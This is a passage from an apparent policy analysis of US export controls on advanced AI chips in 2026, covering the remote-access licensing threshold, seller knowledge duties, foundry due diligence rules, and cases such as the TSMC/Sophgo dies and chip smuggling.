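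The rule followed a scandal over one such supplier, Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company with facilities in Malaysia. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports suspicions that the company diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed told NPR that its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate (*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before BIS released the rule, after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspected of working for China. Until then, the Trump administration had resisted further rules on foreign access to American AI technology.

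### When a sale needs a license

A company now needs a license to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data center if it has "knowledge" that the data center gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's score for a chip's speed, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. A restricted-country company is one that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or any of more than 20 other countries, including Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore counts.

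The license requirement in the new section 744.24 of the export regulations covers sales to close US allies, but not chips installed in the United States. For example, a server maker may need a license to sell to a company that runs a data center in Norway, depending on that company's customers. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the license exceptions that cover many other exports aren't available.

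K can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between two of its sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites that operate as a single pool of resources through physical or digital connections. A Chinese company could still rent 700 Nvidia H100 chips from each of ten unrelated operators and stay under the threshold at all of them, unless BIS treated the customer's own connections between the sites as a link. Ten separate clusters would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they could serve a finished model to many users.

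It's also unclear whether K must add up the computing power it provides to unrelated restricted-country companies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If two Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have about 12.7 million.

In the preamble to the rule, BIS explains that the control also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a restricted-country company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. Suppose A rents 20,000 chips from K and sells access to its chatbot to a Chinese-owned manufacturer in Germany. Read literally, the preamble covers this arrangement, but it's much less clear whether all 20,000 chips would count toward the threshold or only the few used to answer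 the manufacturer's questions.

The rule exempts computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. The system may only rank, filter or suggest things, so one that generates new text, images or code doesn't qualify. The company that relies on the exemption must report to BIS the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the preamble contradicts the exemption by giving operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a license. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it. Companies would also have trouble proving exclusive use, since the same chips can be switched to training a chatbot.

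### The threshold in hardware

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. BIS doesn't translate the threshold into numbers of chips, but National Law Review has estimated them.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12,000,000 | Their aggregate TPP |
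|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 | 12,000,656 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 | 12,007,506 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 | 12,024,000 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 | 12,042,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 | 12,960,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 | 15,552,000 |

A restricted-country company can therefore use three GB300 racks at one data center but not four. That is small by the standards of frontier AI, since 758 H100s are about a twentieth of the chips on which Meta trained Llama 3. It takes fewer chips to reach the threshold with each generation, so a fixed threshold gets tighter every year.

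Aggregate total processing performance (TPP) measures computing capacity and doesn't account for how long a customer can use it. A customer that rents 800 H100s for a weekend has access to the same aggregate TPP as one that rents them for a year, although the second customer can do far more computation.

### Knowledge and red flags in export law

The license requirement in section 744.24 depends on what the seller knows. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) calls such standards relatively untested in export enforcement, although prosecutors have long used similar ones in sanctions and foreign bribery cases.

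In its general guidance on knowing one's customer, BIS tells sellers to start by deciding whether a sale has any red flags, such as a buyer with no apparent use for the product or a freight company listed as the final destination. A seller that sees a red flag has to resolve it before going ahead. If there are none, the seller can generally rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to investigate further. The guidance forbids sellers to deliberately avoid learning bad news, but a seller that asks few questions because nobody in the industry asks more runs fairly little risk under it.

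The government then has to show what the seller knew, which is easier when someone inside the company knew the relevant facts. In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, which makes tools for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was on the US Entity List and had bought under another name. According to the Justice Department, employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real buyer was and hid it from colleagues, including compliance staff.

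### What Note 3 requires of the seller

Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1) makes it much harder for companies that sell to data centers to claim ignorance. To show that it lacks knowledge, a seller is expected to obtain "sufficient information from the foreign data center" about the data center's checks on its own customers, as National Law Review quotes the note. It must also be able to give this information to BIS. The seller has to do this even if nothing about the sale looks suspicious.

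Those checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls any of the data center's customers, even indirectly. This is broader than the license test, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Suppose a Chinese group spins off its AI laboratory as a company in Dubai and keeps 30 percent of the shares. The Dubai company has no Chinese headquarters and perhaps no Chinese parent, but K's checks should still find the stake, and E should learn of it. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS wants to prevent companies from evading the control through restructurings and spinoffs.

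Finding the stake doesn't settle whether E needs a license. Holland & Knight thinks the note may treat a company that controls another as its ultimate parent, even if it doesn't own most of it. If so, E has to consider who appoints the Dubai company's directors and who pays its bills. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps a separate rule on the ownership of listed companies' affiliates on hold until January 10, 2027, so sellers can't rely on settled practice under that rule.

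Lawyers also differ over how much the seller has to collect. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the seller reviewing the data center's process to confirm that it looks into its customers' ownership. According to National Law Review, the seller must collect the screening itself. K could send E its written procedures under the narrower reading, but might have to send the results for each customer, possibly with names, under the broader one. A careful seller will ask for the results, because procedures don't show whether K already serves a Chinese company above the threshold.

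If the data center can't or won't supply enough information, under Note 3 this is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The seller must resolve the red flag before proceeding, apply for a license, or give up the sale. The note has no exception for a good reason, so E would have the same problem if K were bound by a confidentiality clause, or if K rented capacity to H, the reseller in Singapore, and didn't know who H's customers were.

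Suppose E wants to sell K another 2,000 H100s and asks about its customers.

| K's answer | E's position | What E can do |
|---|---|---|
| K supplies its checks, and they show no customer with restricted-country ties | No sign of a prohibited use | Sell, with a written notice of the rule |
| A Chinese company rents 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) | Below the threshold for now | Ask whether the customer will get any of the new chips, and whether K has others like it |
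| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) | E has knowledge | Apply for a license |
| K refuses because of confidentiality clauses | Presumed knowledge | Find other evidence, apply for a license or drop the sale |
| K sells through H and doesn't know H's customers | Presumed knowledge | The same, or have K get the answer from H |

Before the rule, the government had to prove knowledge, so E's ignorance was mostly the government's problem. Now E's ignorance means a lost or delayed sale. If E sells anyway and K turns out to be serving a Chinese company above the threshold, E must overcome a presumption that it knew. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, 758 H100s are worth about $22.7 million, so the penalty for a single sale could reach about $45 million. Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to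 Global Data Centers* (2026) mentions a bill that would quadruple the maximum fines.

This puts pressure on companies that BIS would struggle to inspect. Norwegian officials may not let BIS look through K's records, but K needs chips, and every seller of chips that fall under US export rules must ask for the same information, so K can't easily switch to a seller that asks less. To answer E, K has to question H, and H has to question its own customers. No regulation requires K to write this into its contract with H, but Katten recommends that data centers prohibit restricted-country use and resale in their contracts and reserve the right to audit, suspend and terminate customers. The result would be much like a flow-down, and the penalty for leaving out a clause would be the loss of chip supplies.

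The presumption doesn't help if K gives E complete but false records and nothing in them looks odd. In that case E has probably done enough, and K has broken the law, but someone would have to discover the lie. The presumption can also hurt honest operators. A university computing center with thousands of users may keep poor records of who owns the startups among them, and it would look as suspicious to E as a company with something to hide.

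### How the duty follows the chip

A seller checks K's customers at the time of the sale, but K may sign a Chinese customer two years later. The rule treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips stay in the same racks. K therefore needs a license before it gives the customer access above the threshold. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. American companies' foreign data centers aren't exempt.

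K can't easily plead ignorance, because a seller that ships covered chips without a license must warn the recipient in writing. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists what the notice must contain:

- BIS must authorize any use of the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for restricted-country companies.
- The data center operator, or whoever else makes such a change of use, must get that authorization.
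- That company must also follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

The seller must keep a record of the notice. The duty applies to each later shipment too, so chip seller D has to notify E, and E has to notify K.

Building the server abroad doesn't remove the duty. Under de minimis rules, a foreign-made product can escape US controls if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Companies can't use those rules here if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge that the finished product will be put to a prohibited data center use. If E assembles D's chips into servers in Mexico, the restriction on the chips still applies to the servers.

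The contract clauses earlier in the chain bind a company only if it agreed to them. Section 744.24 binds whoever holds the chips, so a careless contract between E and K wouldn't release K. Enforcing it against K is harder because K has no assets in the United States that BIS could easily seize. BIS could still add K to the Entity List or temporarily bar it from receiving US goods, which would be serious for a business that needs new chips every few years.

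The rule gives little relief to arrangements that predate it. A data center that already provides a "significant volume of compute power" to restricted-country companies must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that applying by that date isn't enough. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies that review export licenses up to 90 days to resolve an application, so an operator that applied two weeks after the rule took effect could miss the deadline even if the agencies kept to schedule. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", though BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 threshold. WilmerHale adds that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition these licenses would lift.

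BIS now also requires a license for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the seller sends BIS monthly reports on the parties, products, quantities and TPP. An American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without this license, but section 744.24 still applies if it serves Chinese customers.

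### The dispute over the 2023 control

In the preamble to the new rule, BIS also argues that some of this business was already illegal. A control from October 2023 requires a license to ship advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS says this has always covered a data center where a restricted-country company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power. National Law Review calls this reading retroactive.

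The old control and the new one catch different arrangements.

| Data center | Chips a Chinese company uses | New 12,000,000 threshold | BIS's reading of the 2023 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 H100s | 120 (60 percent, 1.9 million TPP) | Below it | License needed |
| 2,000 H100s | 900 (45 percent, 14.2 million TPP) | License needed | Not covered by the 50 percent test |
| 2,000 H100s | 1,200 (60 percent, 19.0 million TPP) | License needed | License needed |

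Lawyers have good reasons to contest BIS's account. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity isn't subject to the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Cloud companies relied on that position for nearly 20 years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill Congress hasn't passed that would give BIS authority over remote access. BIS would have had less need of the bill if it already had that authority. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable".

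BIS can answer that the 2009 opinion concerned a company that rents out computing capacity, whereas the 2023 control concerns the shipment of chips. If a company builds a data center in Malaysia mainly to serve one Chinese customer, it's natural enough to describe the chips as shipped "for" that customer. The argument is weaker for a data center that bought its chips for general use and found a large Chinese customer later. The 50 percent figure is also hard to derive from the words "for an entity", and a seller in 2024 could hardly have guessed it.

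The same distinction only partly helps with the new rule. BIS clearly has power over shipments of chips, so it can plausibly make a license depend on who will use them. WilmerHale doubts that this power extends to a foreign operator that already owns its chips and takes on a new customer. BIS claims it does by calling the change of customer a transfer. Companies may have trouble challenging this theory in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. They are more likely to challenge it in their defense if BIS penalizes them.

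BIS advises companies that violated the 2023 control, as the agency now interprets it, to disclose the violation voluntarily. Disclosure can reduce a penalty, but the company would be reporting conduct that its lawyers may consider legal. The law firm Katten recommends consulting counsel first.

### Earlier attempts to check data centers' customers

BIS's earlier schemes also depended on what data centers knew about their customers. In October 2024, it began offering foreign data centers advance approval as validated end-users, which let them receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The review could include detailed questions about a data center's customers, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, and the host government had to give assurances about security. Under the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, approved operators could not have ties to foreign military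 or intelligence users.

In January 2025, the Biden administration made this program part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies had nearly unrestricted access to chips, arms-embargoed countries had none, and dozens of countries in between had national caps measured in TPP. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), one approved company in the middle group could obtain more than six times the cap for its entire country. The rule also allowed small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer each year without a license. That is more than twice the new threshold, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the old figure limited what a customer could buy and the new one limits what a data center can provide to restricted-country companies.

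The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to NPR. The November 2026 rule formally removed it, along with the validated data center program and its controls on exporting model weights. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes how many of the diffusion rule's customer checks had survived in individual deals. For example, agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 set strict security and reporting requirements for approved users, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

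BIS published guidance in May 2025 that told sellers to look closely at data centers of more than 10 megawatts. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reports that BIS listed 11 new red flags, including an unknown installation address and a customer that wouldn't disclose where its headquarters or ultimate parent was. These two red flags concern the buyer of the chips. Under Note 3, a seller must ask similar questions about the buyer's customers, and missing answers count against the seller.

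BIS loosened its controls on some chip sales while it was tightening its scrutiny of rentals. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of denial for licenses to send certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, which includes the H200 but not the much faster B200. An applicant has to show, among other things, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorized remote access. A Chinese cloud company might therefore get permission to install 1,000 H200s in Shanghai while K needs a license to rent it the same number in Norway. BIS can weigh each case, but it would be strange if the chips were easier to obtain in the country the controls are meant to restrict.

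### Nvidia's own limit

Shortly before the rule came out, Nvidia told data center operators that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. This limit roughly matches BIS's interpretation of the 2023 control, since a data center that meets the limit can't have a Chinese company as its main user.

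Nvidia's 51 percent requirement doesn't satisfy section 744.24. An operator with 10,000 H100s could meet it while renting 4,000 of them to a Chinese company, which would give that customer access to about 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold. A customer's share of the operator's business may also differ from its share of the computing power, because customers pay different prices. Nvidia now has to ask who owns each customer and how many chips it uses, since a percentage doesn't show either.

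### Smuggling and the limits of checking a data center

Checks on a data center don't help if the chips never reach it. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China to Hsu and his company.

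Prosecutors said front buyers told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. They said workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, and the smugglers shipped the chips under false descriptions.

Note 3 would have made some of these lies harder to sustain. A front buyer that named a data center in Thailand would have had to produce that data center's checks on its customers, and faking a whole business is more work than filling in an address. But a seller that believes its customer is American isn't exporting anything, so Note 3 wouldn't require it to ask for those checks, which gives a smuggler who knows this a good reason to buy inside the United States.

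Megaspeed may be a better test of the new rule because it runs real data centers and openly serves Chinese customers. Sellers would now need its customer records before shipping it more chips, and the separate license requirement also applies because it is located in Singapore and Malaysia. Better records won't help much if officials hesitate to act on them, as they may have done with Megaspeed. According to Global News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

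### Objections and the government's replies

Much of the early criticism came from law firms that advise the companies affected. Their most practical complaint is that data centers don't keep the records the rule assumes they have. To monitor the threshold, K has to add up the TPP available to each customer, combine the totals for customers with the same parent, and repeat this across linked sites as customers add and drop capacity. This is easy for customers with dedicated clusters, because K knows how many chips it has allocated to them, but much harder for a cloud that moves thousands of customers' jobs between shared machines. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves restricted-country customers from the rest, which would simplify the count but reduce flexibility.

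Finding out about customers' customers is harder still. Existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask, so Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects some data centers to renegotiate agreements with their customers, who may then have to change their own terms of service. K's customers may object to sending D details of their ownership and computing capacity, because D might compete with them or sell chips to their competitors, and because BIS can demand whatever D has collected. An independent auditor could examine the records and give D only a conclusion, but D would need to be sure that BIS would accept this as "sufficient information".

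BIS presents the rule as a modest step, calling it "a logical extension of existing controls". It says in its press release (BIS 2026) that the aim is to bring remote access into line with the treatment of physical shipments. The logic is sound, because a Chinese developer that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia ends up with much the same weights as one that trains on smuggled chips in Shanghai. BIS also argues that this much computing power can support weapons development and cyberattacks. It can point to the exemption for recommender systems, case-by-case licensing and the threshold as evidence that ordinary business can continue.

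The threshold is the least convincing part of that defense. WilmerHale calls it notably low, and it will cover customers with no prospect of training a frontier model. But a lower threshold makes it harder to split a large project among several operators, and a seller has to collect a data center's customer checks at any threshold. Raising it to 50 million TPP would mean many Chinese customers no longer needed a license, but it would save E little work.

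China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it interfered with other countries' trade, Global News reports. Data centers in Southeast Asia stand to lose customers, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. The rule is narrower than the blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers that Heim and Egan opposed in 2023, but it could drive those customers away just as effectively if BIS rarely grants licenses. Some may move to data centers in the United States, which the rule doesn't cover.

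## Checks by chip foundries and packagers

Section 744.24 requires a seller to ask where its chips are going. The rules for foundries apply much earlier, when a chip may not have a buyer yet. A foundry works from the complete design file, so it knows the chip's layout in more detail than anyone except the designer. But the layout doesn't show who will own the finished chip or where it will run.

A foundry may not know how fast the chip it is making is. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyze the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file. The foundry therefore relies on the customer's description, and a customer that is secretly ordering for someone else has good reason to lie.

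A packager sees less of a chip's design than the foundry does, since it usually receives finished dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go inside a chip's casing. But it knows how many dies and how much memory go into the finished package, which the foundry may not. Reuters' *Chinese Firms Look to Malaysia for Assembly of High-End Chips, Sources Say* (2023) described Chinese designers asking Malaysian packagers to assemble graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. US rules didn't restrict that work at the time. John Chia, chairman of the packager Unisem, called its business "fully legitimate and compliant" and said the company had no time to worry about "too many possibilities".

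### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024, TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that TSMC had made a key computing die in Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. US export rules had barred TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest foundry, from making such chips for Huawei since 2020.

The dies had reached Huawei through Sophgo, a Chinese design firm, according to an August letter to BIS from the House Select Committee on China (2026). Sophgo ordered about $500 million of wafers as if for its own products, and Huawei obtained millions of dies. The committee calls Sophgo a front company. Sophgo said in 2024 that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

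TechInsights could show who made the die, but not what TSMC knew when it took the orders. The committee's letter says TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns and faces a "potential" penalty of $1 billion, twice the value of the wafers. The penalty was still only a possibility in August 2026, almost two years after the discovery.

BIS had tried to help foundries spot such orders. In October 2023 it told them to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in most AI accelerators, as a red flag. The guidance didn't help much with bare dies, because a packager adds the memory later. BIS also concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed its performance limits.

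### The presumption of January 2025

Under BIS's foundry due diligence rule, published in January 2025, foundries and packagers can no longer rely on the customer's word. They must presume that any logic chip they want to ship is a controlled data center chip if it is made with 16/14-nanometer or newer technology, or with three-dimensional transistors. Logic chips process data rather than store it. The controlled data center category starts at a TPP of 4,800, about 30 percent of an H100's, or at 1,600 for chips with high enough computing density.

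The company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized", and its datasheet or other statement shows that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packager on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

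A package without HBM gets a higher limit of 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, but the January 2025 text gives no higher limit for 2028. Under one paragraph of the text, foundries must presume that chips *below* the limits are controlled, which is the reverse of BIS's explanation and looks like a drafting error.

A foundry can estimate the number of transistors on a die by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the foundry's process can fit in a square millimeter. Suppose F's process fits 100 million. A 250-square-millimeter die would count as 25 billion transistors and pass. A 320-square-millimeter die would count as 32 billion and exceed the threshold, but this method tends to overcount, so F could use design software to get a better estimate from the layout file. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, far above the threshold.

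The limit applies to the whole package, so two dies of 20 billion transistors count as 40 billion. BIS worried that designers would order a die just under the limit from a foundry and then hire another company to build it into a more powerful chip. Because of the packager attestation, this works only if a packager the US government trusts also lies or makes a mistake.

The first list had 24 approved packagers, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and ASE. It left out Unisem, which a Chinese company mostly owns.

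### Approved and authorized designers

Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. The first list had 33, among them Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, and Boeing. To join, a company must describe its ownership, its ties to governments and militaries, and the advanced chips it plans to make. It must also keep records and let US officials inspect its premises. A committee of several agencies decides on each application. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country can't apply.

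Authorized designers qualify without that review if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, such as Japan and South Korea, and neither they nor their parent company is in a restricted country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it passes to BIS.

BIS meant this to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, only designers that had applied for approval were to be authorized, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to December 31, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, told S&P Global that the extension preserved the status quo for designers in allied countries. A company that applies on December 31 will need approval to stay authorized after late June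 2027.

### What foundries report

Every quarter, a foundry must tell BIS about the controlled chips, or chips it must presume are controlled, that it makes for authorized designers. It lists the products and quantities, and includes a form with 21 questions about each designer. For example, the form asks whether the designer:

- lacks a website, or uses an email address without the company's name
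- shares an address with a military facility
- has senior managers or technical leaders who also work for a company on a US government screening list
- has a parent, subsidiary or ultimate owner based in an arms-embargoed country
- is ordering more chips than a company of its size should need, or paying more than the market price

Any "yes" answer is a red flag that the foundry has to resolve before it ships. BIS gave foundries this work because only a few can make such advanced chips, and they serve many more designers. Foundries don't have to report on approved designers.

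The form works well for exposing a company that barely exists, but it would work less well against a real design firm with a website, engineers and products, which Sophgo appeared to be. Sophgo couldn't have been authorized anyway, because its headquarters are in China. Its orders would have needed a license unless TSMC or an approved packager had packaged the chips and certified their size.

### What changed in November 2026

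The presumption was legally weak because it depended on a worldwide license requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS wasn't enforcing. A foundry could therefore have argued that it didn't need a license to send a presumed data center chip to an unvetted designer outside China. The House committee said that, to its knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. It asked BIS to settle the question and suggested adding a separate worldwide license requirement to section 744.23 of the export regulations.

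The November 2026 BIS rule that created the checks on data centers also covers chip shipments. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), shipping an advanced chip in the controlled data center category now requires a license, whatever the destination, if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

The rule also barred designers in certain countries from using the two routes that depend on counting transistors. These countries are the five where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, and three groups that already faced stricter export rules, which include China, Russia and several Gulf states. According to National Law Review, the test applies separately to the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters, so a designer in Singapore with a German parent fails, as does a designer in Munich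 with a Chinese parent.

| Designer | Its own datasheet | A transistor count by the foundry or an approved packager |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia or another approved company | Enough | Enough |
| Independent startup in Germany | Enough while the startup is authorized | Enough |
| Startup in Singapore | Not enough unless BIS approves the startup | Enough until November 2026 |
| Company based in China | Never enough | Enough until November 2026 |

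Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers can't be authorized, because Israel isn't on the list of eligible countries, and expects immediate disruption for those that BIS hasn't already approved. If an Israeli startup designs an AI accelerator and has TSMC make it, TSMC may need a US license to send the dies to another company in Taiwan for packaging. An equally unknown startup in Japan can avoid that requirement for now by submitting forms.

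TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported on November 20 that the company would halt some orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customers got US licenses. That would leave Chinese designers mostly with the older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said it would comply with applicable rules.

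Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was holding shipments to some non-Chinese designers as well as Chinese ones while it reviewed them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC hadn't confirmed this and that nobody had said how many shipments were involved.

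### What a transistor count can and can't show

The foundry rule depends on how advanced the manufacturing process is and whether a trusted company vouches for the chip. F can determine both, but not what the chip is for. F knows how advanced its process is without asking anyone. This is an advantage over Note 3, under which a chip seller depends on records that a data center could falsify.

The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders, or at least required a license application for them. It also makes front companies less useful, because a new company in Dubai or Singapore can no longer get advanced chips just by describing them as harmless. The company has to get approval, apply for a license or use an older process.

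Authorized designers are the weakest part of the scheme. No agency has vetted them, yet BIS accepts their datasheets, the same kind of evidence that misled TSMC. BIS argues that companies in allied countries are less likely to lie, which is probably true of established ones. But a Chinese group could set up a design firm in Japan under a nominee owner, and F would have little besides its 21 questions to find out who controlled it. This gap will narrow after December 31, when new authorized designers will have to apply for approval and can keep the status for only 180 days.

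Most of the chips that the presumption covers are unrelated to AI training. For about ten years, foundries have made 16 and 14 nanometer chips for phones, televisions and cars. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, said the processor it launched in 2025 had 19 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 rule, TSMC could have shipped a chip like that after packaging it and attesting to the transistor count. Since November, TSMC has needed a license, even though the chip is still below the limit. For Chinese designers, the rule is now close to a ban on advanced manufacturing abroad, with exceptions at BIS's discretion.

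BIS's reason is that it wants "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. This makes sense for a designer with hidden ties to Huawei, but it's hard to see what the government gains from reviewing a television chip by a startup in Malaysia. The startup could apply for approval. The preamble to the 2025 rule describes the list as being for companies that plan to make controlled data center chips, but the regulation itself accepts any company that designs chips or has credible plans to. BIS estimated in 2025 that the original rule would lead to 375 more license applications a year, and closing two of the three routes for so many designers will probably increase that number. Morrison Foerster suggests affected companies raise such concerns in comments to BIS, which are due by January 19, 2027.

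Some Chinese designers will also turn to other foundries. SMIC, a Chinese foundry, already makes advanced processors for Huawei, and BIS can affect it mainly by restricting the equipment it buys. SMIC has limited capacity at advanced nodes, so losing access to TSMC will still hurt these designers.

The presumption also can't catch chips that are diverted after an honest designer has sold them. It applies only to foundries and packagers, and it no longer applies once the chip is part of a controlled server. Nvidia is an approved designer that describes its chips accurately, so the H100s in the Operation Gatekeeper smuggling case would have passed every check at the foundry. TSMC's quarterly reports wouldn't include them, because they leave out approved designers. BIS also expects foreign foundries to check who owns or controls their customers, but even by thoroughly checking its customer D,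 F wouldn't learn that a data center in Norway, three sales later, had rented D's chips to a Chinese company.

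## What cloud providers and chip makers can measure

Once a chip is running in a data center, cloud provider B, which operates the machines, is best placed to observe it. Chip seller D is next, but can observe much less. B can count a customer's chips almost exactly and can often tell AI training from other work. But neither company can determine what a customer will do with a finished model, or who owns the companies that rent from B's customers.

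### Records that already exist

Cloud providers collect a lot of data to bill customers and keep machines running, without reading anyone's files. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already recorded how many accelerators a customer used, how hard the machines were working and how much data moved between them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, also lists power draw and network layout among the data that providers hold for commercial reasons.

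Some of these records are easier to falsify than others. A customer can give a false name, hide where it is connecting from, or change how its software behaves, though changing the software usually makes it slower. But it can't persuade B that it is using 500 chips when it is using 5,000, because B assigned them.

A chip maker mostly loses track of its chips when it sells them. It may hear about a few when an owner makes a warranty claim or asks for technical help, but it knows little about the rest unless their owners run its monitoring software.

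| Information | Cloud provider B | Chip seller D after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's identity | Name, payment details and connection records, some of which may be false | The buyer, which may be a server maker or a front company |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, from billing | Number sold, but not hours of use |
| Power draw and chip activity | Yes, or available with existing tools | Only through software the owner runs |
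| Traffic between machines | Volume and pattern | No |
| Location of the chips | Yes | Only the delivery address, without a location check |
| Code, data and weights | Not normally | No |
| Purpose, and the customer's own customers | Mostly what the customer says | Mostly what the data center says |

The last row matters most for the November 2026 export rule, which depends on who gets the computing power. B can see that A's servers exchange data with thousands of outside computers, but internet addresses don't show who owns the companies using them, so a seller has to rely on the data center's customer records.

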